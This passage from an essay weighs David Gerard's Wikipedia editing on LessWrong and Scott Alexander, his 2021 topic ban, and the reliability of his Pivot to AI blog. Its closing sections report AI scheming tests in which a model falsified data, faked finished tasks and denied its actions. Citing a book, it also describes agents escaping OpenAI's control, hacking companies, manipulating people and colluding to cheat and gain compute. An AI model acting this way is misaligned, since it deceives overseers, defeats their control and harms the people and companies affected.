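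In 2019 a Wikipedia editor called PDVk deleted the section, arguing that all its sources derived from earlier versions of the same article or from RationalWiki. PDVk said that Gerard was the only person on the talk page who disagreed. Gerard accused PDVk of promoting a fringe theory, demanded proof and asked for help on a noticeboard. The section stayed. Gerard had already replied to the circularity argument on LessWrong in 2017, saying that if the sources referred back to him, that made him an expert on the subject. This answers a doubt about his knowledge, but not the objection that several sources drawing on one person's work amount to one source.

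Gerard's editing of the rest of the article is easier to defend. LessWrong's own users had started the article in 2014, against his advice that "having a Wikipedia article is a curse", and they had an obvious interest in how it described them. In 2015 he removed a block of praise, objecting that the article should not read like publicity, which is normal for a Wikipedia editor. But nearly all his changes made LessWrong look worse. He deleted a report of the site's 2018 redesign for lack of reliable sources, and fought to keep a sentence suggesting that the taboo on the basilisk had lasted five years.

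The Wikipedia article could considerably affect how readers saw LessWrong. One LessWrong user recalled enjoying a few posts, looking the forum up on Wikipedia, and getting the impression that it "fixates a weird amount" on the basilisk. The user's friend had decided that everyone there was an idiot, apparently for the same reason.

Wikipedia's article still covered both the basilisk and neoreaction in late 2026, but its editors cited other sources. If the two subjects had depended entirely on Gerard and his friends, they would probably have disappeared once other people controlled the text. Their survival suggests that they belonged in the article in some form, but it does not justify the prominence he gave them or his choice of sources. It also does not completely rule out circularity, because later writers may have read the article while he was its main editor.

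### Scott Alexander and *The New York Times*

Gerard was once on good terms with Scott Alexander and recommended his posts to others, but by 2014 they had fallen out. Gerard thought Alexander was too charitable to neoreactionaries, even when rebutting them, and not charitable enough to the social-justice left. In a conversation that year, Alexander predicted that Gerard would keep attacking him until he refused to "ever engage with anyone who disagrees with him about anything at all". TracingWoodgrains says, in the author's own words rather than Alexander's, that Gerard struck Alexander as an obsessive hater who smeared him.

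In June 2020 Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, saying that a reporter from *The New York Times* was about to publish his surname, which he had tried to keep private. He was a practising psychiatrist, had received death threats, and did not want his patients to know about his life outside work. He admitted that he had not "always done great at this", as quoted by the MetaFilter user Sokka shot first (2021) in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex*. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, which takes Alexander's side, concedes that anyone could have found the name through Google.

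Gerard began working on Wikipedia's article about Alexander the day after the announcement and soon became its most active editor. He cut most of the material unrelated to the *Times* dispute and resisted adding articles that criticised the newspaper. When he failed to get a *National Review* piece removed, he searched it for unflattering lines about Alexander and added those.

A few days later he added an academic paper on AI safety that Alexander had published under his full name. Other editors removed it, and Gerard put it back about half a dozen times. Wikipedia's policy is to prefer leaving out a name that its owner wants to conceal, and TracingWoodgrains believes Gerard was using the paper to get around the policy. The suspicion seems reasonable, even though the paper was already public and listing someone's publications is usually harmless. Hardly anyone had noticed the paper before,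 and Gerard took it up in the same week that Alexander asked for his name to be kept out of print.

Alexander then left his job and published his surname himself. The *Times* published Cade Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", on 13 February 2021. Metz had written critically about Gerard years earlier when reporting on Wikipedia. "i sent Metz SO MUCH material for that NYT SlateStarCodex article," Gerard wrote afterwards, and said he could see "the ghosts" of it in the text. He also said he had encouraged Metz to use Alexander's real name. On SneerClub he told the other regulars that the article was not the one they had wanted but was "good enough".

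Gerard's influence on the article is uncertain. The only evidence for it is his own boasting, and he complained that the newspaper had toned everything down. He does not seem to have been the source of Alexander's real name, since Metz had told Alexander in June 2020 that he had discovered it. Alexander's reply, *Statement on New York Times Article*, is directed at the newspaper. He complained that Metz had over 1,500 other posts to choose from but picked a crossed-out sentence that came with a plea not to take it out of context. He also denied being a bad ally to women in technology.

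After helping with the *Times* article, Gerard went back to Alexander's Wikipedia biography and tried to keep out criticism of the article. An editor listed responses from *Reason*, *The Hill*, *Quillette*, Steven Pinker and others, and Gerard answered that none of them was a reliable source. This was too sweeping, at least for *Reason*. More importantly, he was helping to decide how Wikipedia covered a controversy he had taken part in.

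### The topic ban

Other editors took the matter to Wikipedia's noticeboard for conduct complaints. Gerard told them to "stop casting aspersions" and asked for specific Wikipedia edits that showed a conflict of interest. Someone quoted the rule about personal disputes, which expressly includes disputes outside Wikipedia, and he again demanded evidence from Wikipedia. The demand missed the point, because the evidence was his own posts on other sites.

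Editors then considered a proposal to ban him from the subject. Those who opposed it had better arguments than Gerard did. Loki thought the rule applied only if the hostility was mutual. XOR'easter said that good faith meant not assuming Gerard would immediately look for a loophole, and NorthBySouthBaranof pointed out that Wikipedia's sanctions exist to prevent harm, not to punish people. The last argument has some force if an editor has agreed to stop. Loki's is less convincing, because an editor's hostility can distort an article whether or not it is mutual.

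The discussion seemed to be heading for a warning until Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, intervened angrily. Wugapodes accused Gerard of calling Alexander a neo-Nazi, contributing heavily to a newspaper article that others considered a "hit piece", and pushing his own point of view on Wikipedia despite a conflict "obvious to anyone with eyes". Wugapodes asked how the community could do nothing more than warn him after that.

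The ban passed. Wikipedia's banning policy lets editors impose one by consensus, without going to the arbitration committee. Wikipedia's log of editing restrictions dates the ban to 7 March 2021, a little over three weeks after the *Times* article, and lists it as indefinite. Under the ban, Gerard is "topic banned from editing content related to Scott Siskind, broadly construed" (Siskind is Alexander's surname).

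"Broadly construed" is a standard phrase that extends a ban to closely connected material, and TracingWoodgrains treats this ban as having ended Gerard's work on the LessWrong article too. The sanction was limited, since the editors could have banned him from the whole site, but he kept his administrator's powers and continued removing unreliable sources. Topic bans are common on Wikipedia, and the same log includes editors barred from the topics of darts and Vikings. The ban shows that other Wikipedia editors, applying their own rules, thought Gerard should not be writing about Alexander. They did not rule on whether his criticisms were true or on the rest of his editing.

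Gerard made a broader defence in an argument over effective altruism. He had asked editors on a noticeboard for fringe theories to help keep a scandal-hit figure on a list of prominent effective altruists, and they brought up his record of mocking the movement. He replied that being an advocate for a fringe movement was "not symmetrical" with not being one. He was right that a movement's supporters have interests of their own, and Wikipedia would be worse if only supporters wrote about their movements. But Gerard had a stake in the quarrel too. He had helped with a book against the rationalists, supplied a newspaper with material about one of them and spent years ridiculing them on other sites. An editor without such a stake could have made any of his justified edits.

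### Resignation as an administrator

An older restriction in the log, from the Manning dispute of 2013, forbids Gerard to use his administrator's powers on pages about transgender people or issues. He gave up those powers altogether in July 2025, after a recall petition opened against him.

He resigned more than four years after the topic ban, and an administrator can lose other editors' confidence for many reasons, so the resignation should not be read as a second judgment on his quarrel with the rationalists. His disputed edits to the articles on LessWrong and Alexander also did not require an administrator's powers, since ordinary editors can add a citation or reverse another editor's change.

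## How this history is used to judge Pivot to AI

Wikipedia's editors could stop Gerard from editing articles about Scott Alexander, but no editor oversees him on his own blog. A reader who knows about the quarrel has to decide how much to discount what he and Castor publish at Pivot to AI.

### The June 2023 post

Pivot to AI grew out of a post on Gerard's cryptocurrency blog. Little was happening in cryptocurrency in June 2023, so Castor and Gerard (2023) turned to AI in *Crypto collapse?* and found "the same grift", often run by the same people.

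They argued that "AI" is a marketing label for unrelated technologies. They described ChatGPT as "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete" that produces plausible text but cannot tell whether it is true. They allowed that the technology was interesting and did things, and many of their complaints were about the people selling or buying it. Managers at the National Eating Disorders Association, for example, replaced helpline workers with a chatbot four days after the workers formed a union. The chatbot then gave users harmful advice.

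Yudkowsky comes up in four of the post's seven main parts. Castor and Gerard called an AI takeover "not impossible", but said that current technology was not "within a million miles of that". They said Yudkowsky's only achievements were raising money and finishing a Harry Potter story, and that his institute, MIRI, did almost no research. They summarized him as believing that humanity's only hope was to give all its money to MIRI. This resembles RationalWiki's joke about effective altruism. But they added that he was "completely sincere" and no charlatan.

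Castor and Gerard also linked to RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk in a dig at a musician who had signed a statement on AI risk. They did not tell their readers that Gerard had edited the article hundreds of times.

RationalWiki's editors had mostly treated fear of AI as bad philosophy, but Castor and Gerard also argued that it served companies' commercial interests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told US senators that AI might threaten humanity and asked them to license large providers, which would have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals. Altman also promoted a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Castor and Gerard wrote that the center got about 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. They concluded that a small group of technology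 funders wanted people to worry about science fiction and ignore the damage the funders' companies were doing.

Other critics of the industry hold similar views, so Gerard's need not come from his time on LessWrong. Lennard (2026) made much the same argument three years later in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) also rejected the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thought the fear might help the movement against big technology companies. Merchant wrote after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of not "acting responsibly". Coxon does not fit the commercial theory well, since he gave up a job at one of these companies to issue the warning.

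### How often rationalists come up

Gerard's later output is very different from the 2023 post. Of 85 posts and podcast episodes published between September 2025 and June 2026, none is about LessWrong or the rationalists, and only two are about AI doom or the risk of AI turning on people. The rest are mostly about share sales, layoffs, security holes, bad products and the use of chatbots in newsrooms and government.

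The 85 items come from several separate runs of a few weeks each. They were classified by their titles, notes and linked sources, so the count misses any passing remarks about rationalists. If the items had been a random sample, two out of 85 would be consistent with a true share from under 1% to about 8%. Such posts also exist outside those weeks, including "AI doomsday and AI heaven: live forever in AI God" from August 2025.

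Gerard seems to keep most of his mockery of rationalists for SneerClub. In September 2025 he linked there to a negative review of Yudkowsky's new book, while he shared his Pivot to AI posts in a separate technology forum on the same site.

Friendly interviewers present the outlet in the same way. According to the host's summary of 1/200's *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, Gerard was "at pains to stress" that AI is a financial and economic story more than a technical one. The hosts of Stupid Sexy Privacy introduced him as someone who could explain how the AI bubble resembles cryptocurrency. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions LessWrong. Stilgherrian came a little closer to the subject in 2024, when he and Gerard discussed the cultural context of the idea of a robot uprising.

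### Should the history count?

The best-known judgements of Gerard are TracingWoodgrains's article and the Wikipedia topic ban, and neither is about Pivot to AI. The article is about his work on wikis, and Wikipedia's editors imposed the ban before the outlet existed. A critic who cites either against Pivot to AI would also need to explain why it applies there.

The argument is that someone who has spent a decade collecting unflattering material about a group will keep selecting evidence the same way. On Wikipedia, Gerard deleted a survey showing that few LessWrong users were neoreactionaries. Readers who don't know about this history can't take it into account, so Gerard should mention it when he writes about rationalists.

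Gerard's defenders can answer that he knows the subject first-hand, as few journalists do, and has never hidden his hostility. He also lists his sources. He did so for 49 of 50 podcast episodes from the same period, and the exception was a day with no story. Even Pivot to AI's *Unreal Engine 6 goes AI, wants to bring back NFTs* (2026), a light item about a games company, has five sources, including the company's own plans. His defenders can therefore argue that anyone who dislikes a post should say what is wrong with it.

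How much this history matters depends largely on whether bias on Wikipedia predicts errors on a blog. Gerard's worst Wikipedia edits were selective, but the case against him does not depend on invented facts. The most likely fault in his posts about rationalists is therefore omission, which readers will not discover by following his links. This is a good reason for caution about those posts, but it has little bearing on a post about share sales, where his obvious hostility to the AI industry as a whole matters much more.

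The two sides also disagree about what a blogger owes his readers. Gerard took on a duty of neutrality when he edited Wikipedia, but he makes no such promise at Pivot to AI and is entitled to choose only foolish stories there. Like any opinion writer, he still owes readers accurate facts and a fair account of what his opponents said.

Whether Gerard discloses enough is harder to settle, because he discloses his opinions much more fully than his history. Readers of the June 2023 post could see that its writers despised Yudkowsky's ideas, and learned that Gerard had written about effective altruism before. They did not learn that he had been a LessWrong regular, or that other Wikipedia editors had banned him from writing about one of the best-known rationalists. One sentence about this history would have been enough, and most of the outlet's posts would not need one.

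Castor has no comparable history with LessWrong, but she still writes for Pivot to AI. Gerard credited both of them with a May 2026 episode that compared SpaceX's share sale to a cryptocurrency fraud. They relied on the company's filing with the US financial regulator, two Bloomberg reports and an announcement about stock-index rules. Gerard's quarrel with the rationalists is no reason to distrust that work. Castor also signed the June 2023 post, so she shares responsibility for it, including what it says about Yudkowsky.

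### Checking some posts

Checking five posts can reveal errors but can't show how often Gerard makes them. Four of the five were chosen because they concern AI risk, where his history is most likely to matter, and only the June 2023 post was checked beyond its headline. Even if all five had been chosen at random, finding one faulty post would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

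The June 2023 post is strongest on the killer drone story. A US Air Force colonel had described a simulation in which a drone attacked its operator for not letting it destroy targets. *Vice* reported this as fact, and Yudkowsky reacted as if a scenario he had warned about had come true. Castor and Gerard explained that the simulation had never happened. They linked to copies of *Vice*'s article before and after its corrections, and quoted Edouard Harris, an AI safety specialist who had corrected Yudkowsky. They were less careful about why people had believed the story. They asked why anyone would program an AI that way, but the usual worry is that a badly chosen reward produces behaviour nobody intended.

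Their account of Yudkowsky is worse. They wrote that warnings of AI doom "originate with" him, but the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about whether people could keep an ultraintelligent machine under control. They were right that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* endorsed air strikes on data centres, but left out that he meant the strikes to enforce an international ban on training the largest models. They gave no source for the claim that MIRI did almost no research. Their only source for a workshop joke about posting bombs to AI companies was a tweet by Émile Torres, another fierce critic of the movement.

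Their argument about the Center for AI Safety's statement is also weak, because an organisation's funding doesn't explain why everyone signed its statement. One signatory they mocked was Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who was neither a technology funder nor a follower of Yudkowsky.

They did publish a correction to the post. They had originally written that a Texas professor used the plagiarism checker Turnitin on students' essays, when he had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote them. They did not correct anything about Yudkowsky or MIRI.

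The scheming story came two years later. "Scheming" means that an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests with the safety company Apollo Research that found "behaviors consistent with scheming" in several leading models. OpenAI's researchers also tested an early method of reducing it. Gerard's headline the next day was "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet".

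The headline was defensible at the time if it meant that no AI was plotting serious harm in the real world, since OpenAI was reporting controlled tests. Apollo Research later reported in *Scheming research* that a model released in November 2025 sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks or denied what it had done, but thought the model was probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. The headline is still misleading as a description of OpenAI's results, because the behaviour OpenAI reported already existed.

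Dismissing AI risk looks much worse after the events of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control in May and reached the internet, and how agents began hacking other companies in July. (So8res is Nate Soares, who wrote the book of that name with Yudkowsky.) In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Groups of agents also worked together to cheat on tasks and get computing resources. The three writers were promoting a book and had a reason to choose frightening examples, but OpenAI had admitted to the hacking at the end of July. People can still argue about whether the agents had secret aims of their own, but they can no longer treat the whole subject as imaginary.

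Another headline, from April 2026, looks worse in hindsight for a similar reason. Gerard called Anthropic's Claude Mythos "the AI hacking model too good to release! Allegedly". By July, AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems, which made a dangerous hacking model harder to joke about. His doubt was reasonable in April, because outsiders could not try the product Anthropic was praising.

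The same month, Gerard called Mustafa Suleyman, then head of AI at Microsoft, an "AI doomsday crank". He linked to Suleyman's essay "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" and to a video in which Suleyman's team promised to keep humans in charge, so readers could judge for themselves. Anyone who makes that promise presumably thinks that losing control is possible, but that is very different from predicting doomsday. Gerard was applying a label from his quarrel with the rationalists to a conventional technology executive.

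Gerard's broader scepticism has fared worst. In 2023, he and Castor wrote that AI was still "at the extremely unreliable chatbot level" and that there was no reason to expect more data to make it think like a person. The title of his October 2024 interview, *AI Just Doesn't Work*, made a similar claim, but the host chose it and qualified it with "#NotAllAI", so it would be unfair to hold Gerard to those exact words.

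By 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In July, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that AI had solved "yet another century-old problem". *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) argues that AI models were still much less capable than experienced mathematicians, but it calls the models' results "stunning", including the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points.

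A Quanta writer began reporting on the subject in autumn 2025 with doubts much like Gerard's. The writer was used to hype after 25 years in journalism and had found chatbots unreliable. The reporting turned up far more than the writer expected.

These results refute the claim that AI doesn't work. Gerard now stresses the claim that AI companies won't make money, which the results don't disprove. In August 2025 he predicted that the AI bubble would last until 2027, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

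Gerard's coverage of AI-written apps, an ordinary business story, makes a useful comparison. In September 2025 he asked where all the small apps were if AI was so good at writing code. He returned to the question on Pivot to AI in June 2026 with "We found the missing AI apps! And nobody downloads them". The only source he listed was *Writing code vs. shipping code*, a working paper on AI coding tools from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. He linked to it, so readers could check his claim about downloads. In the headline, he also admitted that the apps he had called missing did exist.
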